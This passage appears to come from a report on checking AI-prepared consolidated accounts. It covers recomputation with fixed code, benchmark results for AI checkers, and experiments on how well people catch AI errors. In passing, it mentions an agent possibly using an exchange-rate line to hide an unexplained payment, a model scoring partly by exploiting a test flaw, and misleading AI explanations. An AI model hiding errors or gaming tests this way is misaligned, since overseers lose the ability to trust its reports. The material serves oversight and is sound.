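The table won't reveal the missing entry for unrealised profit, however. Profit would be 16.0 and closing equity 93.04, so the table would still add up. A second calculation, which starts from the equity in each company's own books, can find this error:

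- P has 60.00, A has 46.00, B has 23.04 and C has 5.00, which makes 134.04.
- Subtracting P's investments of 41.00 leaves 93.04.
- Subtracting the unrealised profit of 1.00 leaves 92.04.

This works only if the program calculates the 1.00 from the stock records. If it reads the amount from the agent's list of entries, it will subtract nothing and produce the same wrong answer. Neither calculation of equity reveals the wrong exchange rate used for B's profit, because that error doesn't change total equity.

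A language model shouldn't do these calculations if fixed code is available. The most similar work in Benchek and colleagues' test was preparing schedules and accruals, which includes carrying the right balances into the close. This was the weakest category for Claude Fable 5, the best model overall, which met 51.0% of the criteria.

### Tying the accounts to cash

The cash flow statement shows how the group's cash changed during the year. Its opening and closing cash must equal the cash on the two balance sheets, and the profit it starts from must equal the profit in the income statement. If P's ledger shows a dividend payment of 5.0, the same amount should appear in the cash flow statement and the table of equity.

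The consolidated cash flow statement has to exclude payments between group companies. If B owed A nothing at the start of the year, it paid A 7.0 during the year, which is the 10.0 of purchases less the 3.0 still unpaid. A statement that leaves this 7.0 in both receipts and payments will still show the right closing cash, so the program needs to check the internal payments separately.

The purchase of C also needs an adjustment. P paid 4.0, but if C had 0.5 in the bank that day, the purchase reduced the group's cash by only 3.5.

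Exchange rates complicate the comparison. Suppose B's cash rose from $2.1 million to $2.3 million. The first amount at the opening rate and the second at the closing rate are both €2.00 million, so cash in euros hasn't changed. But B generated $0.2 million during the year, which is €0.18 million at the average rate. The cash flow statement therefore needs a separate line of −€0.18 million for the effect of exchange rates. As with the translation difference, the program should calculate this line from the rates. Otherwise, an agent could use it to hide a payment it can't explain.

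Checking that cash agrees can miss some errors. Many companies start the cash flow statement with profit and subtract any increase in stock. Failing to eliminate the unrealised profit overstates both profit and the increase in stock by 1.0, so the two errors cancel and cash still agrees.

### What recomputation cannot settle

**Does P control the company?** A program can apply P's ownership percentage, but it can't decide whether P has control. IFRS 10 requires a new assessment whenever the relevant facts change, even if P did nothing to change them. For example, C might break the terms of a loan, which could give the bank the right to direct C's main activities. P would still own 100% of C but might no longer control it. In 2013 the IFRS Interpretations Committee confirmed that such a breach requires a new assessment and that the outcome depends on the facts. If P has lost control but the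 ownership table still lists C as a subsidiary, every proof above will still pass.

**Recomputing the accounts may not reveal false inputs.** Suppose B's staff report the right total for stock but label all of A's goods as bought from outside suppliers. The program finds no goods from A, calculates an unrealised profit of zero and passes a group profit of 16.0. Here the shipment in transit is a clue, because it means B's stock from A must be at least 0.2. Often there will be no such clue, and someone will have to compare the labels with purchase invoices or count the goods. VeriFin has the same limit, since its verdict depends on the facts and calculation it receives.

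**Is an unusual deal recorded in the right place?** Suppose P buys another 10% of B at the year end for 3.00, when 10% of B's net assets is 2.30. Under IFRS 10, the difference of 0.70 goes directly into equity. If the agent proposes a loss of 0.70 and a person approves it, profit is 0.70 too low but total equity is right. Replay will reproduce the same loss, so it won't reveal the error.

Internal losses can cause the opposite problem. Suppose A sold B goods for 4 that had cost A 6, because customers would no longer pay the old price. A program that removes every internal gain and loss would value any goods B still holds at 6. Under IFRS 10, such a loss may indicate a real fall in value, which the group accounts should recognise.

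Some deals have no single settled rule. In one of the IASB's examples, a parent sells most of a subsidiary to another company that it influences but doesn't control. The parent makes a gain of 200 but reports only 146 of it in profit. Companies may use this treatment now, but the IASB has not set a date when they must. People have to choose and document the group's treatment, which a program can then apply.

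Recomputing the eliminations with a separate program won't reveal an error if the program and the agent apply the same wrong rule. Suppose both take A's margin of 40% from the same policy note and treat it as a markup on cost rather than a percentage of the price. For goods priced at 2.5, both will calculate a cost of 1.79 (2.5 ÷ 1.4) and remove a profit of 0.71 instead of 1.00. Their results will agree, but group profit will be 0.29 too high. KPMG's warning about agents that share a flawed model applies equally to ordinary code that follows the same instructions as the agent.

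The average exchange rate could cause a similar problem because it only approximates the rates on the transaction dates. If B earned nearly all its profit in December, when the rate was close to $1.15, the right figure would be nearer 4.78 than 5.00. A proof that always uses 1.10 would reject the more accurate figure.

To reduce this risk, the person who writes the checking rules should work from the accounting standards and the group's approved policies, without copying the agent's instructions. KPMG also recommends testing agents against known good results, and code can be tested the same way. Deloitte's currency example, with a known translation difference of $2.05 million, would be a suitable test. It contains no internal sales, so it wouldn't reveal the confusion between margin and markup. The program therefore also needs a test case with internally sold goods still in stock and their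 original cost on record.

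## Can a second AI system check the first?

A second AI system may catch some of the errors that fixed code misses. Fixed code finds only the errors that somebody has written a test for, and it can't judge whether a delivery note supports an entry. The second system's value depends on how many of the first system's errors it finds and how often it questions correct figures.

### Errors in finished accounts

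*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured both rates on the accounts of 43 large US companies. The main test used 105 sets of simplified accounts. In 62 of them, one number was wrong by anything from 0.5% to more than 20%, and the other 43 were clean. Each model received a balance sheet, an income statement, a cash flow statement and a list of relationships to check, and had to decide whether the numbers were consistent.

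The table shows the 14 complete runs and a fixed program that tests 15 accounting relationships.

| Checker | Errors found | Clean accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
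| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models wrongly flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts. Seven of those flagged all 105 sets, so their 100% detection rate doesn't show that they can tell accounts with errors from clean ones.

A flaw in the test helped Claude Sonnet 4 achieve its perfect result. Raising $532 million by 0.5%, for example, gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise show whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, the model found 49 of the 62 errors (79%). It still raised no false alarms, but with just 43 clean sets, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%. The paper doesn't break down the 13 missed errors by size or type.

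The fixed program found all 24 errors that broke a link between two statements, such as a net income that differs between the income statement and the cash flow statement. It found only 2 of the 16 errors in sums within one statement, because the other 14 broke relationships that none of its 15 rules tested. The size of the error hardly mattered. The program found 63% of errors below 1% and 47% of those above 20%. On the full collection of 1,942 errors, raising the tolerance from 0.01% to 5% cut the share found from 53% to 22%.

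Adding more rules didn't solve the problem. A version with 30 rules found every error but also flagged every clean set, because some of the new rules assumed that the simplified accounts showed every line.

The models made the same mistake. Panda classified GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to a real difference that was not an error. For Cisco, the model added up cash, money owed by customers and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in lines that the simplified accounts left out. The instructions encouraged this objection by including a check that those three items added up to the total. An alternative set of instructions includes a warning about omitted lines, but the comparison didn't use it.

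The false-alarm rates may therefore be much lower with better instructions and a full trial balance, though nobody has shown this. The rates also varied between versions of the same product. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the clean accounts, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged all of them. An upgrade could make a useful checker useless, so a controller should repeat the test whenever the model or its settings change.

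Even a well-behaved checker may add less to a consolidation than these results suggest. If somebody changes one number in the finished group accounts, rerunning the consolidation with fixed code will find it. Wrong or missing entries, such as a forgotten elimination of unrealised profit, are harder to find because they can leave the accounts consistent. A checker that sees only the finished accounts then has no inconsistency to find. It needs B's stock records and A's costs to notice the missing 1.0.

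### Finding an error and explaining it

An alert is much more useful if it identifies the wrong entry and why it is wrong. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these abilities separately. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 a financial statement along with invented transactions that should add up to each line. The table shows GPT-4's results.

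| Task | One error | Several errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the statement is wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 90% | 75% |
| Find the wrong row | 74% | 59% |
| Rank the right accounting standard first | 26% | 19% |
| Complete every stage, including a corrected statement | 4% | 3% |

Both models are now very old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The published version of this work, *AuditBench*, also distinguishes finding an error from explaining it. Neither model wrongly flagged a correct statement, possibly because the transactions behind each line were available, but the test differs from the one on the 43 companies in too many ways to be sure.

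Newer tests also suggest that models struggle to combine a lot of information. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, which contains over 900 financial documents from 2025 at three levels of complexity. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, did worst on the most complex cases. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,102 tasks from company filings and found large gaps in reasoning across documents. A consolidation has the same difficulty, because the evidence for one elimination may be in two companies' ledgers and a contract.

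A controller who tests an AI checker should therefore score detection and explanation separately. Suppose the checker correctly flags the 0.2 between A and B but wrongly attributes it to a returned delivery. The alert is still useful, but someone who follows the explanation will record a loss that never happened.

### How much should the checker look up?

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) studied how an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, decides how much evidence to look at. The reviewer received short briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Some briefs contained one deliberately seeded error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer had a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts per lookup, so checking every figure took nine lookups.

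In the first experiment, Lijo limited the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 wrong briefs at each limit. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The zero is partly due to the scoring, which counted an error as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the right figure. Still, thorough checking mattered far more in this test than a careful reading of the draft.

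In the next experiment, the reviewer chose how many lookups to make. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, while skipping the check has an expected loss of 600 minutes multiplied by the chance of an error. The two are equal when the chance of an error is 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. Above that rate, a full check loses less time than no check.

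The reviewer, when told the true error rate, roughly followed this rule. At 2%, about three quarters of reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, 54% checked every line, and from 10% upwards all of them did. But the reviewer rarely chose anything in between, even when a partial check would have been cheaper. At an error rate of 5%, the expected costs are:

- **No lookups:** 5% of 600, or 30 minutes.
- **Nine lookups:** 27 minutes, with no errors left.
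- **One lookup:** 3 minutes plus 68% of 30, or about 23 minutes.

The same reasoning works for a group close if the controller allows for imperfect checks. A check is worth doing when the chance of an error, multiplied by the share of errors the check finds and by the work an escaped error would cause, exceeds the work of checking. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to confirm that the 0.2 is in transit, and 20 hours to correct the accounts later if it isn't. The check is then worth doing at error rates above 1.7% if it always finds the error, or above 3.3% if it finds only half of such errors.

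The rule fails if the checker is given the wrong error rate. When 30% of briefs were wrong but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the checker made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. It let a wrong figure through in nine of the 40 briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the checker called the rate unverified but still checked nothing.

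When the instructions gave no error rate, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to keep a vendor's accuracy claims out of the checker's instructions. The software can also open most records in seconds during a close, so it makes more sense to require the checker to open the source of every important entry, and to have fixed code confirm from the log that it did, than to let the checker choose which sources to open.

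The experiment tested one reviewer model on a simple task, with the costs written into its instructions. Claude Haiku 5.5, which drafted the briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the study couldn't test how well the reviewer finds natural errors. Having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review these drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and no wrong figures got through either way. Paying for a better first system may sometimes be a better use of money than adding a second one.

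### A system with separate critics

The software company Isotopes AI built a more elaborate arrangement, which *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* describes. It works in four steps:

1. A planning agent writes the steps of the job and the criteria for an acceptable result, and a user approves them.
2. Other agents write code for each step, and the software runs it.
3. Critic agents, which use models from other providers, compare the result with the criteria. They can reject it and send it back.
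4. After repeated rejections, the system asks the user for help.

In the case with nine invoices, a critic caught the three extraction errors, which were missing invoice numbers, dates and dollar totals. The agents needed four attempts to fix the invoice numbers and two each for the dates and totals. A fixed rule that rejects empty fields would also have found all three errors.

The full system correctly reported a $40 discrepancy in 18 of 20 attempts, while a single agent did so in 6 of 10. This is limited evidence that the critics helped. Every attempt used the same nine invoices, and if the two systems were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The full system also divided the work among specialists and retried failed steps, which could also explain the gap.

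The single agent did worse when asked to check its own work. In three of the five attempts where it had found the right discrepancy, it switched to a wrong answer. Five attempts is a very small sample, but the results don't support vendors who present a second prompt to the same model as an independent review.

Isotopes AI also analysed 522 customer sessions. Critics asked for changes in 392 of them, and users rejected the final result in 41, or 7.9%. The company treats the rest as successes, but a user who accepts a result may have missed an error. The company also did not measure how often critics rejected correct work.

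The paper multiplies the failure rates of its layers of critics, gets 7.8%, and notes that this matches the observed 7.9%. The match doesn't show whether the critics fail independently, because the calculation, apart from rounding, is 392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48, which must equal 41/522 whatever the critics do. The final critic's results are more informative. It rescued only 7 of the 48 sessions that earlier critics had failed to fix, so errors that survive one check may well be harder than average for the next.

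### When both systems make the same mistake

The usual case for a second system assumes that each checker's chance of missing an error doesn't depend on what caused the error or on whether others missed it. Under that assumption, if 2% of items are wrong and the second system misses 20% of the errors, 0.4% of items remain wrong. Another checker that misses 20% of those would reduce the figure to 0.08%.

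Suppose instead that some errors have a cause that affects every AI system involved, so no checker finds them. Each checker still misses 20% of the remaining errors, independently of the other checkers.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Items still wrong after one checker | After two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 0.56% | 0.27% |
| 25% | 0.80% | 0.56% |
| 50% | 1.20% | 1.04% |

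If half of the errors have a common cause, the first checker misses three times as many errors as the simple calculation predicts, and adding a second checker makes little difference.

Two models may make the same error because they learned the same mistaken accounting treatment from similar training data. Even different models may receive the same ambiguous instructions. If the group's policy says that C joined "in the second quarter", both may assume 1 April when P gained control on 1 June. They may also rely on the same false record, such as a stock list on which B's staff have mislabelled A's goods.

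None of these studies measured how often two AI systems miss the same accounting error. Panda's test does show that different systems can wrongly flag the same accounts. The seven models that flagged all 105 sets came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax. If a controller had asked several of them for a second opinion on clean accounts, all of them would have reported a problem.

Using a different provider's model is still sensible, but it removes only one of the common causes. The checker should also receive the original documents and work out its own answer before it sees the first agent's explanation. For the 0.2, it could start with the dispatch note and B's warehouse receipt, decide which entry they support, and then compare that entry with the proposal.

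The 20% in the calculation also has to apply to the errors the first agent makes. A checker may find almost every transposed digit in a test file and still miss that the agent regularly translates profit at the closing rate. The best test cases are therefore the first agent's past errors, plus deliberately inserted errors of kinds that haven't occurred yet.

### The work that false alarms create

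Most items in a decent consolidation are correct, so even a modest false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for the people who have to investigate every alert. Suppose a close contains 1,000 items, of which 20 are wrong. The checker finds 16 of the errors, and a person needs 10 minutes to investigate each alert.

| Correct items wrongly flagged | False alarms | Alerts that are real errors | Hours of review |
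|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 16 of 16 | 3 |
| 1% | 10 | 16 of 26 | 4 |
| 8.2% | 80 | 16 of 96 | 16 |
| 21% | 206 | 16 of 222 | 37 |
| 95% | 931 | 16 of 947 | 158 |

Checking all 1,000 items by hand would take 167 hours and give the reviewer a chance to find the other four errors. A checker with a 95% false-alarm rate would save only nine of those hours. The last three rates are the upper limit for Claude Sonnet 4 and the results for Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 in the test on the 43 companies. They apply to whole sets of accounts rather than single items, so the table illustrates the workload but doesn't predict it.

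Combining two checkers means trading missed errors against false alarms. Suppose each misses 20% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items, independently of the other. If an alert from either one is enough, together they miss 4% of errors and wrongly flag 19% of correct items. If both must agree, they miss 36% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct items. Reviewing every alert from either checker is probably worth the extra work for the largest entries, but could overwhelm reviewers when there are thousands of small matches.

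### Where an AI checker adds something

Fixed code should go first, because it can recalculate totals, eliminations and exchange differences without the false alarms that most models raised. An AI checker is more useful for questions that require reading:

- **Does the document support the entry?** In the FinBalance test, about half of one model's otherwise correct entries cited the wrong documents. A checker can open the delivery note for the 0.2 and compare the invoice number, goods and dates with the entry.
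- **Do two documents contradict each other?** The purchase contract for C may give a different control date from the register.
- **Does the commentary agree with the accounts?** An agent could report the right revenue of 145 and then attribute the growth to B when most of it came from C.

Some evidence suggests that models can do this kind of work. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* reports that the best models found over 60% of the inconsistencies in complex documents, including some that the documents' writers had missed. Kensho develops AI for the financial data company S&P Global, so it has an interest in the result. Even so, a checker that finds 60% of contradictions could help a lot where nobody would otherwise compare the documents.

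It also helps to give the model two documents to compare. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a test on financial misinformation, models did much better when they could see the original text next to the altered version. For a consolidation, that means attaching a contract and the ownership table and asking whether they agree, rather than asking whether the accounts look right.

An AI checker that misses up to 40% of contradictions can't show that there are none, so it should be able to add questions to the reviewer's list but not remove any. If fixed code reports that the unrealised profit is missing and the AI checker gives a convincing explanation, a person should review the explanation while the failed check stays open.

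## How well do people catch errors in figures prepared by AI?

The person who reviews such an explanation may also make mistakes. Several recent experiments measured how well people find errors in work they believe an AI prepared. The participants checked emissions tables, school grades and budgets, not consolidations, so the exact percentages won't apply to a group close. The results still show which errors reviewers tend to miss and which remedies had no effect.

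### Comparing a number with its source

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested people on one of a reviewer's most basic tasks, checking a reported number against the table it came from. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a website for paid online tasks and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

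The share of errors that participants caught depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error in the value | Share caught | Similar error in the example group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | A's claim on B entered as 3.3 instead of 3.0 |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | About 77% | A's profit for last year reported as this year's |
| Value that breaks the definition in the instructions | 31% | C's freight in distribution costs, against group policy |

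More than two thirds of participants accepted the value that contradicted the definitions at the bottom of every screen. They did even worse on one correct value, which only 21% accepted and the others rejected. To judge that value, they had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

Participants judged about two thirds of the last seven values correctly. Four of those values were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven without looking at the tables would have scored 57%.

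These differences greatly affect how much a controller can rely on review. Suppose an agent makes a material error in one close out of ten, and human review is the only control. If reviewers catch 82% of the errors, 1.8% of closes end up materially wrong, compared with 6.9% if they catch 31%.

The participants had no particular training in emissions reporting, and a group accountant should know the group's policies much better than they knew the definitions, so the order of difficulty probably carries over to accounting better than the percentages do. Beck and colleagues also had no control group working without AI suggestions. Some participants might have misread the same tables on their own, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors they missed because they trusted the AI.

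### Effort, money and attitudes

Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one, while the other half only had to click. Those who had to type rejected fewer values, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. Overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 68% with typing and 66% without, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

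Even with equal accuracy, one arrangement can be better for a close than the other. A needless question to A's bookkeeper takes a few minutes, while a missed error of 1.0 makes the group's profit materially wrong. A controller should usually accept some extra questions to catch more errors.

Offering a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of pay of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, so stronger incentives could still have an effect.

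Early experience with the AI didn't matter much either. Participants whose first three values were all correct did about as well on the remaining seven as those whose first three were all wrong. This gives little reason to expect that a few conspicuous mistakes in the first month would keep reviewers alert afterwards, although a trial of ten tables is very short.

Attitudes towards AI were a better predictor. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason. Even so, a manager who pushed to buy an AI agent is probably not the best person to review its work alone.

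### Does it matter that an AI did the work?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. To measure it, researchers need to show people the same work under different labels. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which of them were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

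| | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points from fair | 1.58 |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

In the harsh version, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds and locations. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. In the lenient version, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant.

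The effect of the label was smaller than the errors that remained under both labels. A teacher who left the proposed 5 unchanged would have been 3 points away from the fair grade. Even when the proposed grade carried a colleague's name, the average teacher ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points away, although finding the correct grade only required counting to five. Some teachers may have had their own reasons to depart from the count, but the proposed grade evidently influenced them strongly.

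The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain because some confidence intervals overlap. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw strictness as a sign of competence. This explanation is somewhat doubtful, because teachers in their study rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both versions.

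If accountants react to errors on the strict side as the teachers did, they may question an AI's false exchange loss of 0.2 less readily than a false gain of 0.2, because the loss looks prudent. This is a guess based on one experiment on grading, but it is a reason to check for errors in both directions.

### Finance managers reviewing budgets

An experiment with more relevant participants had a different result. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) recruited managers in finance and human resources, including finance directors and controllers. The finance managers had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents with planted errors. Depending on the group, the instructions attributed the drafts to an AI tool the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

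The researchers scored each review from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing errors or flagging correct items. The average across the 813 managers analyzed was 0.48 when the work was labeled as an AI tool's and almost identical when it was labeled as a human's. The managers apparently trusted an AI tool no more than a junior colleague, but their reviews were far from reliable in either case.

The term "AI employee" also made no significant difference on average. It did seem to make a difference for managers whose companies already listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. In an earlier survey of 1,261 managers, 23% said their companies did this.

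| | All managers: AI tool | Change with "AI employee" | AI already on the chart: AI tool | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

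In that subgroup, managers reviewed the same documents less well, more often wanted somebody else to look at them, and felt less responsible for the result. The pattern is plausible but needs confirmation. If the same 23% applied to the final sample, the subgroup had about 190 people split across three labels. Companies also chose whether to put agents on their charts, so some other feature of these companies could explain the result. The researchers found no sign that size, industry or AI use did.

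The study is an early draft, and HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* mentions a newer version from July 2026. Three of the researchers work for the consulting firm BCG, whose *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. It doesn't mention that the draft found no such effect among managers as a whole.

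Of the managers with the AI tool label, 98% requested another review when it was free, but only 45% did when they lost money for asking unnecessarily. If a reviewer in a close can pass every item to somebody else for free, the requests are almost no help in identifying which items are doubtful.

### What accountants do in practice

Accountants use these tools for months, much longer than the minutes an experiment lasts. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* describes how Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied this longer use. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one company's AI-based accounting software.

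Firms that used AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes an average of 21.6 days after the end of the month, so the AI users finished in about two weeks. They also supported 55% more clients a week, and the heaviest users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week. Their ledgers used 12% more separate accounts.

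The firms chose whether to use AI, as Choi and Xie acknowledge in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), their entry in a public register of experiments, so these results are associations. A well-organised firm may be quicker both to adopt new software and to close its books. A larger number of accounts also indicates more detail, but a detailed ledger can still have transactions in the wrong accounts.

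Choi and Xie also ran a pilot experiment that assigned AI help at random, to separate cause from association. Participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. This is better evidence that AI can help with the task, but categorising transactions is a small part of a close, and people who are more accurate on average with AI may still make errors they would not have made alone.

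The researchers did see signs of such errors. According to MIT Sloan, accountants tended to follow the AI even when it suggested differing categories for an uncertain transaction. The software attaches a confidence score to its suggestions, and experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. In *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, an article from Stanford's business school, Murray (2025) adds that junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions the software flagged as uncertain. To explain the gap, MIT Sloan says only that experienced accountants may be better at interpreting the scores.

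Accountants with more experience used the AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals. A group could copy this division of work by letting the agent code A's routine haulage invoices and having an accountant decide how much December haulage is still missing.

None of the 79 firms was a large group, and the study didn't cover consolidation. Accounting experience alone may not help a reviewer at head office as much, because they may know very little about C's suppliers, whereas a bookkeeper can often recognise a strange payment by a familiar client.

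The survey collected opinions and didn't measure errors. Of the accountants surveyed, 62% worried about mistakes by AI, while nearly half said AI helped them meet deadlines and improve accuracy. Only about a tenth used AI in their daily routines, so many of the answers must reflect expectations more than experience.

### Too little trust

Reviewers can also underuse good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them more information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

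The second mistake is easy to make in accounting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an entry is wrong. A reviewer reads B's stock list and finds a sign that is four times as likely to appear when the entry is wrong as when it is right, which increases the chance of an error to 31%. An AI checker then raises an alert that would be equally strong evidence on its own. If the two signs are independent, the chance rises to 64%. But if the AI read the same stock list and noticed the same thing, its alert adds nothing, and the chance stays at 31%. The same applies when both the reviewer and the AI conclude that an entry is right.

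The underweighting is less certain to carry over, because radiologists are trained to form their own view of every image, while a reviewer of accounts often starts from someone else's number. Still, a controller's staff could easily dismiss a correct alert about unrealised profit, particularly after a few false ones. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall.

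Distrust is sometimes justified, for example when most of an AI checker's alerts are false. Problems arise when controllers decide how much to trust a system based on one memorable mistake or a general opinion of AI, rather than its record on the group's own accounts.

### Why errors get through

Most figures in a real close are right, which creates a difficulty for reviewers that these experiments largely removed. More than half of the last seven values in the emissions experiment were wrong, as was every grade in the teaching experiment. If 20 of 1,000 items in a consolidation are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time and will rarely get feedback that suggests a problem. Beck and colleagues also warn that their task may have been too short to show the effects of fatigue. For both reasons, reviewers in a monthly close may well do worse than the participants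 did.

Reviewers also ask different questions when they are given a number. If they had to work out the group's profit themselves, they would ask what belongs in it, but when they see a profit of 16.0 they are more likely to ask whether that figure is plausible, which it is. Psychologists call this pull towards a given number anchoring. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people anchored more strongly on AI suggestions when they had less time, which is a concern for any review on the last evening of a close.

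Another study they cite found that misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. If an agent wrongly attributes a difference to goods in transit, its note may therefore do harm even if the adjustment of 0.2 is right, because the reviewer could apply the same wrong reason to the next difference.

Disagreeing with the agent usually takes more work than agreeing. A reviewer can approve the 0.2 with one click, but rejecting it may require finding the delivery note, writing a comment, proposing another entry and waiting for B's staff to answer. The typing requirement in the emissions experiment took far less work than that, and it still reduced the number of corrections.

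Finally, people may check less carefully when they think somebody else is responsible. An agent prepares the entry, an AI checker passes it, an accountant approves it and the controller signs the accounts. The accountant and the controller can each assume that another step would have caught an error. The budget experiment offers some support for this explanation, but only in the subgroup with AI on the chart.

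### What might help

The most direct way to counter anchoring is to have reviewers write down their own estimate before they see the agent's figure. For the unrealised profit, the software could show the reviewer that B's unsold goods are carried at 2.5 and cost A 1.5, ask for the adjustment, and then reveal the agent's figure. The experiments on emissions tables, grades and budgets didn't test this method, so the case for it rests on how anchoring works. It also takes time, so it makes sense for the largest items and those that need the most judgement, but not for many small matches.

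Beck and colleagues propose separating the job of flagging wrong figures from the job of correcting them. One person would flag the 0.2, and another would investigate and propose the right entry. This should remove the incentive to approve an entry just to avoid work. The researchers haven't tested the idea, and their results suggest a drawback, because people who didn't have to type a correction also rejected more correct values.

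They also suggest placing known errors throughout the task, since three wrong values at the start had no lasting effect. In a close, somebody could add a false invoice match to a copy of the review queue and see whether the reviewer rejects it. The errors need to include breaches of policy as well as wrong digits, or reviewers will mostly practice finding errors they already catch. Adding 20 known errors to 1,000 items with 20 real ones would raise the share of wrong items only from 2% to about 4%, so reviewers would still be looking for something rare. Even if the known errors don't improve attention, a company can use them to measure how well its own reviewers catch mistakes.

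A second reviewer helps less than it seems if both reviewers see the agent's answer first. Two people who each catch 31% of errors would together catch 52% if their misses were independent. But Beck and colleagues note that people correcting a machine's suggestions tend to make more systematic errors than people working from scratch, and that their agreement can overstate quality because the same suggestion influenced them both. The second reviewer, like an AI checker, should therefore start from the source documents.

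Who reviews the figures also matters. Sending items with low confidence scores to experienced accountants fits what Choi and Xie observed, but it won't catch errors that the software makes with high confidence. Including at least one reviewer who is sceptical of AI should increase both the number of errors found and the number of false alarms.

The time someone spends on a review is weak evidence of how well they did it. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. Those who spent more time in total did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other factors, but the simple correlation was close to zero. A record of the documents a manager opened and the questions that followed would be more informative than a log showing that the manager kept the accounts open for an hour.

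To keep responsibility clear, Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each agent with a named person who answers for its work, and setting review standards so that people don't ask for a second opinion in place of a proper first review. Calling the software a tool instead of a colleague is easy and may help in companies that have given their agents job titles.

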